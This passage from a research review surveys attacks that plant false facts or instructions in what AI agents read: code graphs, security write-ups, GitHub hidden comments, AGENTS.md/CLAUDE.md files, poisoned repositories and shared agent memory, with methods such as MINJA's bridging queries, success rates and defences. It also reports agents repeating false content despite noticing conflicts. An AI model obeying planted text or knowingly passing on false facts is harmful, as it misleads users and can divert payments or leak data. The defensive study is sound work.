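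| Model | Specific prompt, data from the tool | Specific prompt, pasted data | General prompt, false data | General prompt, genuine data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 27% | 73% | 73% |

The general prompt is useless, because agents doubted genuine data exactly as often as false data. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of records is false, and that the prompt raises an alarm on a share $c$ of false records and a share $f$ of genuine ones. After an alarm, the probability that the record is false is

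$$\frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When $c$ and $f$ are equal, this is $\pi$. For example, if one record in a thousand is false, a record that triggers an alarm still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false.

The specific prompt has high success rates, but using it requires already knowing which function was planted. The study also reports no test of this prompt on genuine data. The models gave way so readily to the general prompt that they might abandon a true claim just as quickly if someone suggested that an attacker had planted it. The tool's fixed response may also have helped, since an agent that queried the graph again would have noticed that the result never changed.

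The researchers also propose several measures they didn't test. One is to use cryptographic signatures that tie each entry to its origin. Another is to check whether a change in the graph has a matching change in the code, which would address the altered properties because a real repair changes both.

### False advice for security agents

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, offer an explanation for when agents accept a false fact. They studied agents that look for software flaws using public write-ups in which security researchers describe how they exploited a flaw. The attacker is an outsider who publishes a false write-up and waits for an agent to retrieve it. Writing one took 30 to 60 minutes. A successful write-up led the agent to dismiss a real flaw, pursue one that didn't exist, or attack a real one in a way that couldn't work.

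The agents searched a collection of 8,651 write-ups and worked on 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. They rejected the false claims about three well-known vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. They adopted the false claims about seven vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' training data ended, all of which concerned how software behaves while running. In the last case, which involved the Redis database, an older model adopted the false claim, while Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it based on its prior knowledge of Redis.

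Park and colleagues explain this with what they call the Verification Boundary. Let $S$ be the material the agent can inspect, such as source code, and $K$ what the model learned in training. The level of a claim $c$ is then

$$L(c; S, K) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ can confirm or refute } c \\ 2 & \text{if } S \text{ cannot, but } K \text{ is enough to judge } c \\ 3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

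Agents nearly always rejected false claims at level 1 and adopted them at level 3. At level 2, the outcome depended on the model. In one challenge, an agent retrieved the false write-up but rejected its claim after reading code that contradicted it. In another, the agent adopted a false claim about an outside component it had no information about. None of the agents tried to run a test or look up the exact software version.

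The researchers assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly by looking at which claims the agents adopted, so some agreement between level and outcome was built in. They also removed correct write-ups from the collection to study an agent without competing evidence. The classification still fits *Oracle Poisoning* well. An agent with access only to the graph could neither inspect the invented function nor remember it from training, which puts the claim at level 3. When agents also had access to the code, the claim moved to level 1 and acceptance fell sharply.

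Models don't learn most of a company's internal facts in training, so an agent can't check those facts against what it already knows. A newer model with broader public knowledge would be no better at spotting a false one. Detection depends on whether the agent can reach another record. Correct accounts of a new vulnerability usually appear on the public internet in time, but the only correct record of an internal fact may be the one that the insider changed.

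Park and colleagues got much better results from a prompt than Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did. They told agents to separate the claims they could check against the available material from those they couldn't, and adoption fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero on five challenges. The prompt gave agents a definite task instead of a general warning, but it can't make up for missing evidence. These agents had source code to check claims against, unlike the agents that had only the graph.

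Retrieving several write-ups also helped when correct ones existed, but an attacker could publish several false ones that agree. The researchers therefore recommend that an agent look for more evidence or ask a person when its plan depends mainly on a claim it can't check. An accounts agent could apply the same rule when a bank account changes.

### Tests on newer models

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum et al., 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Eon sells the simulated business systems that the benchmark uses. In one task, a user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels for updates first. The ticket system listed the ticket as solved, but planted messages in both channels claimed that someone had reopened it.

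Sixteen of the 19 models wrongly reported the ticket as open, in 47 of their 48 runs. The other three, including Claude Opus 5.5, did not do so in any of their nine runs. In one of its three runs, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the ticket's history showed no reopening.

These agents had a second source that contradicted the false one, but that defence, which had worked for the code graph, largely failed here. Much of the reason is probably that the user asked the agent to check Slack for recent updates, which implied that the channels might be ahead of the ticket system, as they often are in a real office. It was also less obvious which source to believe, because a ticket system and a chat message can each be out of date, whereas code is clearly more reliable than a description of it. Sadon and colleagues advise that an agent follow the record the company relies on and tell the user about the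 conflict.

False content misled the models in 42 or 43 of 57 runs on each of three tasks, which planted it in a Confluence page, a Google Drive file and a SharePoint item. These figures don't isolate the effect of planted facts, because the Confluence page also said that certain tickets must not be counted. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had three violations of any kind in the 36 runs of the category that contains these tasks and the Slack task, so the false content in those four tasks misled it at most 3 times out of 12.

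Yang and colleagues gave plausible false search results to four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false information about half the time, and did so on 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading tool results can make an agent perform worse than it would with no tool.

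An agent that notices a conflict often gives the false answer anyway. In one run of the Slack task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted that the ticket system still showed the ticket as solved, but reported it as open. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted false program output. One model had mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs, and the other in 96%. Across all 14 models in their main test, only 4% of the answers that repeated false search results or program output included a warning to the user.

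## Code repositories and instruction files

The cleaning function that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues invented existed only in a graph describing a company's code. An insider would normally have needed a colleague's approval to add a fake function to the code itself. But a coding agent reads much more of a repository than its code, and some files go to the model in every session, whatever the programmer asked for. The approval requirement may therefore not make a repository a safer source for agents than a wiki.

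### What a coding agent reads

A coding agent has tools for reading, editing and running code. The programmer's prompt is a tiny part of what its model receives. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. In one request from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the five-word test prompt made up 0.03% of the total. Most of the rest was text from the vendor, such as instructions on how to behave and descriptions of the available tools. They ran each agent in an empty folder, so a request from a real project would also contain some of the project's own text.

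The agent looks for some of that text itself. To fix a bug, it opens source files, including programmers' comments, and perhaps the documentation. Other text is loaded automatically. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent programs and found that Claude Code loaded the five latest commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe their changes. Three other programs loaded the names of the project's files. Agents also commonly load the name and description of each available skill, and read the full skill only when they decide to use it.

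Teams also write files specifically for agents. AGENTS.md is an open format that many coding agents read, and CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's own version. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the folder where the user starts it and in every folder above, and loads those in subfolders when it works there. By default, it reads AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md. GitHub Copilot's coding agent reads both files, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

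These files are now common in public software. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found at least one of the two files in 26% of them, and in 60% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. The rules most often cover coding style, how to build the software, and how the agent should work. Private company repositories may differ.

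The main obstacle for an insider who plants a wiki page is getting agents to retrieve it. Instruction files avoid this obstacle because agents load them automatically, whatever the user asks. If a contractor adds a line about which software package to use for invoices, every colleague's agent that loads the file receives that line, even if the colleague only wants to correct a spelling mistake.

A planted rule may also look ordinary. Zarzycki found that 74% of the directives in these files give no reason, so a new one without a reason wouldn't stand out. An AI agent may have written the rule, since about a quarter of the 106,279 commits that changed these files carried an agent's mark. The mark doesn't show which words the agent wrote, and a colleague who sees it may not know whether the programmer asked for the new rule or the agent added it because of something it had read.

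### Roles and scopes

Models give some parts of their context more weight than others. An agent program divides the context into messages and assigns each a role to show whose words it contains. OpenAI uses five roles, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool (the results of tool calls). Model developers train models to follow the higher-ranking message when two conflict, partly as a defence against planted instructions. When a search tool returns a wiki page, the page normally has the tool role, which has the lowest priority.

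The program assigns the role based on where the text comes from, not who wrote it. In the versions Li and colleagues studied, Codex and Claude Code gave AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md the user role, as if the programmer had typed them. Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code gave such files the system role, the same as the vendor's own rules. A line that a contractor committed last week can therefore outrank a page the agent has just looked up, and in those last six programs it can also outrank the programmer's request.

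Text also has a scope, which determines where and for how long it applies. Text with session scope disappears when the agent closes. Project scope means that the text returns whenever someone runs the agent in that project, and user scope means that it follows one person through all their projects. Li and colleagues describe each source of context as

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the text, $\rho_k$ its role and $\sigma_k$ its scope. They call it context privilege escalation when text from a source $S_j$ gets into another source $S_k$ and

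$$\rho_j < \rho_k \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_j < \sigma_k$$

For example, an agent might read a web page and save a sentence from it in the project's instruction file. The sentence's role then rises from tool to user or system, and its scope widens from session to project.

The attackers in this study are outsiders without write access, so they have to trick the agent into copying their text into the instruction file. An insider with commit permission can write to that file directly. A project-scoped file also suits an insider because it reaches everyone who works on the repository.

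Li and colleagues used an AI-assisted tool to find 463 sources of context in the code of the 12 programs, then ran the programs to check each source. They confirmed 282, between 15 and 41 per program, and report that all 282 are vulnerable to privilege escalation. Of the confirmed sources, 183 (65%) had the system role and 181 (64%) had project scope. Instruction and memory files made up 68 of the 282, and skills and other add-ons made up 79.

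An insider may not be able to use all 282 ways into the context, because some are settings on the user's own computer, which a colleague normally can't edit. The researchers confirmed each source by putting a random marker in it and checking that the marker reached the model with the expected role. They also used a harmless instruction to test 1,761 routes from a lower-ranking source to a higher-ranking one. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction reached the higher-ranking source on 1,315 routes, and the agent carried it out on 1,034. In a separate demonstration, text in a proposed change led an automated code reviewer to approve a security flaw that it otherwise caught.

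The developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions that address some of these problems. Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a list of every source their agent loads, including each source's role and scope. Companies could use this list to identify which files they need to protect.

Anthropic's documentation describes some protections in Claude Code. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working folder, because someone else may have committed the import. It also removes most HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it. These comments don't appear on the displayed page, so removing them brings what the model receives closer to what a human reader sees.

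### Hidden text on GitHub

Elsewhere in a repository, HTML comments often do reach agents. Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes) can contain them, and most agents receive the underlying text, including comments that the displayed page hides. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) provided the first large count of how people use this hidden text to address AI.

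The researchers collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests created on GitHub between June and September 2026. They added about 48 million items, including comments, from an incomplete archive of GitHub activity going back to August 2025. Of these 142.7 million items, 4.9 million contained hidden text after the researchers filtered out routine markers from automated tools. Two language models, used one after the other, narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI. The researchers discarded 7,890 because their hidden text came entirely from forms that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, then reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. This left 2,281 findings, or about 16 per million items.

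| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project instructing or coordinating its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | Agents claim an issue so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A notice to leave one section for a person to fill in |
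| Attack on someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | An attempt to make a project's agent reveal its secrets |

Two thirds of the text therefore came from projects addressing their own agents. This use rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests in four months.

A filter that removed all text addressed to an AI would stop a lot of legitimate work. It would have removed about 52 other messages for every attack in these findings. The problem is worse for AGENTS.md because the whole file is addressed to an AI.

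Removing only the attacks requires more accurate classification than the models in the study achieved. After the check for copied forms, 1,019 items that the second model had labelled as attacks remained, and the human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them (3%). The model had put 11 other attacks in the wrong category. Projects often phrase instructions to their own agents as commands, which are hard to distinguish from attacks when a model is given little more than the title and the hidden text.

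Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five models, using simulated tools. Four of the models carried out none of them, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out eight. Removing every HTML comment stopped all eight, but it would also disable the projects' own hidden instructions. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four models that carried out no attacks, gave no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, so it didn't do the legitimate task in those runs either.

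They recommend filtering by author, which means removing hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's members write. This suits the 43 attacks they found, since accounts with no connection to the project posted at least 29 of them. But it would not remove an insider's text, because the project trusts its members.

An insider would also have an advantage in writing such text. Nine of the attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which outsiders had to learn by studying the project's files. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers in 10 projects that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone able to comment could type the same marker, and a member of the team would know what it looked like. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real marker, and they didn't test whether the agents check who posted one.

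The study is weak evidence on how often insiders do this. It covers public projects and leaves out visible text, commit messages, code and instruction files, which are the places an employee could most easily use. In the closest case, a project's lead developer hid an instruction in the README, the introductory page of a repository, telling agents to buy certain tokens. The instruction targeted visitors' agents rather than those of the developer's colleagues.

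### How often poisoned repositories succeed

Someone with write access can also change a repository so that an agent does damage while carrying out a normal task. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that poisons copies of open-source repositories. Each attack was meant to leak data, delete files, alter security-related values or install a backdoor. The attacks succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (72%), with several tries allowed in each case. Success rates were 65% for Claude Code, 73% for Codex, 74% for OpenClaw and 75% for DeepSeek's agent.

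Each of those programs ran with a different model, so the rates don't show whether the program or the model made the difference. The researchers therefore collected the 384 successful cases in a benchmark, TrojanBench, and ran them on other combinations of program and model. The choice of model mattered much more. Changing the model inside one program moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the program around one model moved it by at most 9. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.8, at 28–29% in every program. The rate was 57–65% for GPT-5.6 Luna and above 49% in every program for DeepSeek V4-Flash and GLM-5.2.

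Switching to another model from the same developer didn't reliably lower the attack success rate. In DeepSeek's agent, attacks succeeded more often against V4-Pro (61%) than against V4-Flash (54%), but the rate fell from 56% with GLM-5.2 to 28% with GLM-5.3.

TrojanBench includes only repositories where the attack had already succeeded against at least one agent, so these figures can't be read as the chance that an arbitrary malicious commit will succeed. The agents also received the poisoned code without a colleague reviewing it first. The results show what can happen once a malicious change is in the repository, and code review is supposed to keep such changes out.

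### When code review protects agents

A commit carries its author's name, as a wiki edit does. If the team requires approval, an insider also has to write a change that a knowledgeable colleague will accept. But if the change is merged, a line in an instruction file may influence an agent more than a wiki page could.

Review protects agents best when they read only approved text and reviewers can check whether that text is accurate. Reviewers can often check code, because they can see whether a function exists, read what it does and run the tests. Review helps only where the team requires approval.

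Reviewers probably check documentation less carefully than code, because a wrong sentence in a handbook can't crash the program. However, an agent may act on that sentence, and if it is in an instruction file, the agent will receive it every time it runs. Li and colleagues describe careful maintainers who overlook planted text, but these scenarios are invented and don't measure how much real reviewers miss. A diligent reviewer could also approve a planted claim about an outside supplier or service because nothing in the repository contradicts it.

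Nobody has to approve an issue or comment before an agent reads it, and closing an issue doesn't remove its text. When Nakibly and Babo checked on November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact.

Agents may also read a change before anyone has approved it. A programmer reviewing a colleague's work often has an agent open the unmerged branch, a separate copy of the project that contains the proposed change. The agent can then load the branch's instruction files and commit messages. Rejecting the change keeps it out of the main project, but the agent has already read it.

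Since July 2026, GitHub Copilot's automated code review has normally taken its instructions from the branch under review instead of the approved one (GitHub, 2026). GitHub made this change so that teams could test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets someone submitting a change edit the reviewer's instructions in the same change. GitHub notes that such instructions can't make Copilot block a merge, so a team that wants a firm barrier still has to require a person's approval. That person might look less closely if Copilot has found no problems.

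A compromised account also weakens review. The commit carries a trusted colleague's name, which may make the reviewer less suspicious. An intruder who controls two accounts could use one to approve a change made from the other.

Teams can close some of these gaps without giving up instruction files. They can require someone who understands the agents to approve every change to those files, and they can have reviewing agents take their instructions from the approved branch, as Copilot did before July. Rules that must always hold belong outside the instruction files. Anthropic says that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells companies to put strict limits, such as forbidden commands, in centrally managed settings. Claude Code enforces those settings whatever the model decides, so a contractor can't lift the limits by editing CLAUDE.md.

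## Shared agent memory

An agent writes its own memory notes from what people tell it and what it reads, so the notes usually don't need a colleague's approval, which a team can require for additions to an instruction file. When several people share one memory, anyone who can talk to the agent can influence what it later tells the others.

### How an agent remembers

A model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so a separate program has to save notes and put them back into the context. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two operations. Let $M_{t-1}$ be the memory before session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request and $\tau_t$ everything that happens in the session. Then

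$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The retrieval operation $\rho$ picks the notes $c_t$ that match the request, and the program adds them to the context before the agent starts work. The write operation $U$ updates the memory when the session ends. Suppose a contractor tells the agent that the printing supplier has a new account number. $U$ may turn this into a note, and $\rho$ may return the note weeks later, when the accounts clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier.

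Some systems save whole sessions, while others have a language model extract the useful facts, merge them with older notes or link them in a graph. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that a summarizer can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes made a claim sound more certain than the user had. If the contractor said only that the supplier might have changed banks, the clerk's agent could still find the change recorded as fact.

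### A team agent in a chat channel

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack scenario involving a workplace agent that serves everyone in a chat channel. The agent extracts facts from the shared conversation and uses them for all members, so any member, or anyone using a compromised account, can influence its answers to the rest. The paper's example is Claude Tag, an agent for Slack that Anthropic launched in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), anyone in a channel can give it tasks, and it remembers relevant information from the channels it is in.

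Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* explains that the agent saves notes from public channels in a memory that the whole Slack workspace shares. In private channels, the agent can read this memory but saves notes from those channels separately. A contractor who talks to the agent in a public marketing channel could therefore get it to save a note that it later uses in the finance team's private channel.

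The set of possible writers *W(p)* contains the people with editing rights if *p* is a wiki page, but everyone who can talk to the agent in any public channel if *p* is a note in the workspace memory. Anyone who can ask the agent a question has this permission without being granted it separately. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag is off by default in channels that include a Slack guest, which would exclude contractors with only guest accounts. Wang and colleagues did not attack Claude Tag, so their work doesn't show whether it would store a false account number.

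### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can poison a shared memory without direct access to it, using an attack they call MINJA. The agents in their tests save past questions with the reasoning that answered them, then retrieve the three to five records most similar to a new question as worked examples. The attacker wants the agent to answer every later question about one item with the answer for another. For example, an agent that looks up hospital records could respond to a question about one patient's prescriptions with another patient's.

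The attacker can't write such a record, so the agent has to produce it. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the answer is in the second patient's file. The agent's reasoning then includes a step connecting the two patients, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, and the system saves this step with the question.

A question with an odd explanation attached would not closely match what other users ask, so the attacker repeats it several times, cutting a little more of the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples and keeps making the false connection. The last saved question looks normal, but the reasoning saved with it still leads to the wrong patient.

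For each pair of items, the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions, mixed with 30 or 50 unrelated questions from other users. On average, the agents produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and for 76.8% of later questions about the targeted item.

| Agent | Model | What the attacker swapped | Attack questions that worked | Later questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
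| Hospital records (MIMIC-III data) | GPT-4 | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records (eICU data) | GPT-4 | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Answers | 100% | 68.9% |

The shopping agent saved only sessions that the user judged successful. This check did not stop the attacker, who was the user in the malicious sessions and so judged them.

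The attack was easier in these tests because the memories were nearly empty at the start. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of other users' questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate for medications and products stayed above 80%.

They also had GPT-4o screen the questions. A prompt that described the trick used on the hospital agent caught 131 of 135 attack questions about patients, but none of those aimed at the shopping or multiple-choice agents. A general prompt to flag anything risky caught 123 of the 135, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

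The attack requires a memory that users share. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would have to use the victim's account. Dong and colleagues consider using the account far more feasible than gaining control of the system itself.

### Memories that select and rewrite

MINJA works best when the system saves its reasoning whole. Wang and colleagues, who were presenting a rival attack, retested it on three systems that extract and rewrite what they store. Each system started with 2,000 harmless entries, and MINJA succeeded only 1–26% of the time. The extraction step often dropped part of the false reasoning or split it into separate notes. However, MINJA also succeeded only 6–45% of the time when the agents stored everything unchanged, so rewriting doesn't explain all of the difference from the original results.

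The researchers' own attack puts the false content and an invented name into one sentence. Extraction tends to leave names unchanged and to keep a sentence together when its parts depend on each other. After a single message, the three systems gave the attacker's answer to 77–95% of later questions that contained the name. Getting colleagues to use an invented name is hard. An insider might avoid this problem by attaching a false fact to a name colleagues already use, such as the printing supplier's, though the researchers didn't test this.

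An attack's success can depend heavily on which model decides what to save. Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant, and succeeded in 71–100% of trials with six models but only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which usually did not save the planted text. When separate memory software did the saving and Claude Opus 4.6 only wrote the answers, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The planted text in the Hermes test was a harmful medical recommendation, which a cautious model has much more reason to reject than a new account number.

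Yang and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, traced planted instructions through five memory systems. In 93 series of tasks using GPT-5.6 Luna, they added an instruction to the result of one tool call in an agent's first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They then had another model refine the instruction for each memory system and repeated the tests.

| System | What it keeps | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | The same, after refinement |
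|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past sessions | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

The systems differ mostly in how much of the original text they return to the agent. A-MEM searches its notes directly, and Memora can follow links from a fact to the session it came from. Mem0 has a model extract facts, which may remove a planted instruction before it is saved. Graphiti saves the session but returns only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run, it stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the statements it returned.

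An extraction step that loses an instruction may well keep a planted fact, such as a false account number, because it is designed to extract facts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the extracting systems stored plain false statements in 87–100% of attempts. A graph that records which account belongs to which supplier could easily store a false account number too.

A memory that already holds many conversations offers more protection. Yang and colleagues ran a harder test with tasks from four kinds of work and about 50 earlier conversations in memory. The agent obeyed the instruction in none of the later tasks with Letta and in about 5% with A-MEM and Memora. A team agent's memory would probably be at least this full. But a low rate per task adds up over many tasks. With Memora, the instruction took effect at least once in 45% of runs.

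Planted text can also spread within the memory. An agent that obeys a planted note may save new notes about what it did, and these would remain if the original were deleted. Across the five systems, 18–40% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these newer notes, rising to 37–63% after refinement.

### Poisoning a colleague's memory by email

An insider who can't talk to a colleague's personal agent can still reach it by emailing the colleague. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) tests this route with an attack called GhostWriter. The targeted agents save information from incoming emails and calendar invitations. A message might claim that a coworker has a new email address, so that the agent later sends confidential documents there.

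Researchers ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory agents and four models. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time when the user later made a matching request. The lowest rate was 28%, for the agent ExpeL running on Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL treats memories as examples of past work instead of established facts.

Torres and colleagues assume that internal attackers know coworkers' names, current projects and the organization's structure, and that this knowledge makes their messages more convincing. They did not measure this advantage, since they compared agents, models, goals and wording styles but not insiders with outsiders. Inside knowledge could hardly have improved storage, because 98% of planted messages were already stored. It might matter more for retrieval or for getting past a defence.

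When the researchers asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the messages written as commands but only 6% of those written as false facts or polite requests.

They also built a defence, AM-Sentry, which checks notes before the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. Under the strictest policy, a model scores each proposed note from 0 to 1 on seven points, where higher is safer. The software rejects the note if the score for possible harm is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates

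$$F = 0.6 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{sensitivity}} + s_{\text{source}}}{2} + 0.4 \cdot \bar{s}_{\text{other}}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ is the average of the remaining four scores. The note needs at least 0.4 to pass, after which a second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first.

The source score is 0.8 for an internal contact and 0 for an untrusted outsider. Because it has a weight of 0.3 in the total, a coworker's message scores 0.24 points higher than the same message from an outsider. MemSentry, the detector that never quarantined a verified insider's note, has the same weakness. AM-Sentry's separate test for harm could still catch a malicious coworker, but Torres and colleagues don't report how often it would.

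With three of the four models, agents saved fewer planted notes under the strictest policy, 15% on average. Agents using Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, still saved 77%. Adding the check at retrieval brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. For A-Mem, the agent reported on in most detail, the similarity between its answers and the correct ones fell by 0.01–0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models. The defence also adds up to two model calls for each saved note. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, so an employee who learned how it scores notes might succeed more often.

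### A guarantee against one planted note

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a defence with a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed. Its first step is to sign every note the agent saves with a secret key and ignore notes without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, this stopped every attack by someone who wrote directly to the database. Signatures don't stop an insider who attacks by talking to the agent, because the system signs the notes the agent itself saves. With signatures alone, attacks by legitimate users succeeded 93–100% of the time.

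The limit comes from random sampling. The system retrieves $m$ notes, picks $k$ of them at random, and has the agent answer from those. It repeats this $n$ times, and a judge model sorts the answers into correct, malicious or neither, with the largest group deciding the result. If $t$ of the $m$ notes are planted, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k}$$

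The attacker needs planted notes in more than half of the samples, so for an odd $n$ the chance of success is at most

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{\,n-i}$$

With one planted note among 20, and five samples of five notes each, $p$ is 0.75. Each sample has a 25% chance of including the planted note, and there is a 10.4% chance that at least three samples include it. Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials. In another 150 trials, the attacker planted the note through conversation, as in MINJA, and the defence reduced the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

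The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of planted notes grows. The limit on the attack's success rate rises to 40.2% with two notes and 68.4% with three, and an insider could plant three just by mentioning the false account number in three conversations. Sharma suggests limiting how many notes each user can add and rejecting near-duplicates. The guarantee also depends on the memory containing enough genuine notes on the subject. With only ten, the limit for a single planted note is 41.5%, and the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials.

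Random sampling is as likely to leave out a true note as a false one. By the same arithmetic, a correct account number that appears in only one of the 20 notes would reach most of the samples only about 10% of the time, so the agent would often fail to find it. The loss was modest in Sharma's test, where the agent answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly with the defence and 90% without it.

Sharma defined a correct and a malicious answer for each scenario in advance, but it isn't clear how a company's judge could recognize a malicious answer about an internal fact without already knowing the correct one. The defence also takes ten model calls per question instead of one.

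### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses already try to plant notes in other people's AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies while reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days.

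All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Tools for creating such buttons are freely available. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but did not report how often they worked. So while the finding is good evidence that companies want to influence assistants' memories, it is only weak evidence that they succeed.

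The buttons target personal memories. A team that promotes its own tool to colleagues on a wiki page could also try to promote it through a shared agent's memory, and would need only one message because colleagues use the same memory.

Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This advice is sensible for a personal memory but less useful for a team's, where most notes come from other people's conversations with the assistant and unfamiliar ones are normal.

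### How a memory note differs from a wiki page

| | Wiki page (Confluence) | Team agent's note (Claude Tag) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Anyone allowed to view the page | Anyone in the channel, by asking the agent; administrators can open the files |
| Who is named as its author | The account that made each edit | The agent writes it; the conversation shows who prompted it |
| Who can delete it | People with permission; the page history allows reversal | Anyone in the channel, by asking the agent; only an owner can delete it from the files |

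People can come across a false wiki page while looking for something else. They would normally see a memory note only if they asked the agent what it remembers, and even then they would get the agent's description of its notes. The administrators' view described in Anthropic's documentation is more reliable because it shows the stored files.

To identify the person behind a note, an investigator has to find the conversation it came from. Claude Tag keeps a full record of each session, which anyone in the channel can open. But a note from a public channel can appear anywhere in the workspace months later, to people who never saw the original discussion. Editing or deleting a Slack message doesn't change what the agent has already received, so a contractor could delete the message that led to a false note and the note could remain. The session record should still help an investigator, because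 Anthropic keeps the transcripts of old sessions until someone deletes the channel's or workspace's data.

When any user can delete notes from an agent's shared memory, errors are easy to correct. A clerk who spots a wrong account number can tell the agent to forget it. But an insider can also delete a correct note, or delete a false one after a payment based on it has gone through.

Notes can also remain after actions that people expect to delete them. Removing Claude Tag from a channel does not delete the channel's memory, and adding it back restores that memory. An organization's custom data retention period does not apply to the notes. If a public channel becomes private, notes already added to the workspace from that channel stay there until an owner deletes them, according to Anthropic.

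## Limiting who can write and what their text can do

Deleting a false memory note repairs damage already done. An organization can act earlier by reducing the number of people whose text reaches an agent and by restricting what the agent may do after reading it. Most document systems already have settings that limit who can write. Restricting the agent requires newer software, based on an idea from the 1970s.

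### Ordinary permissions

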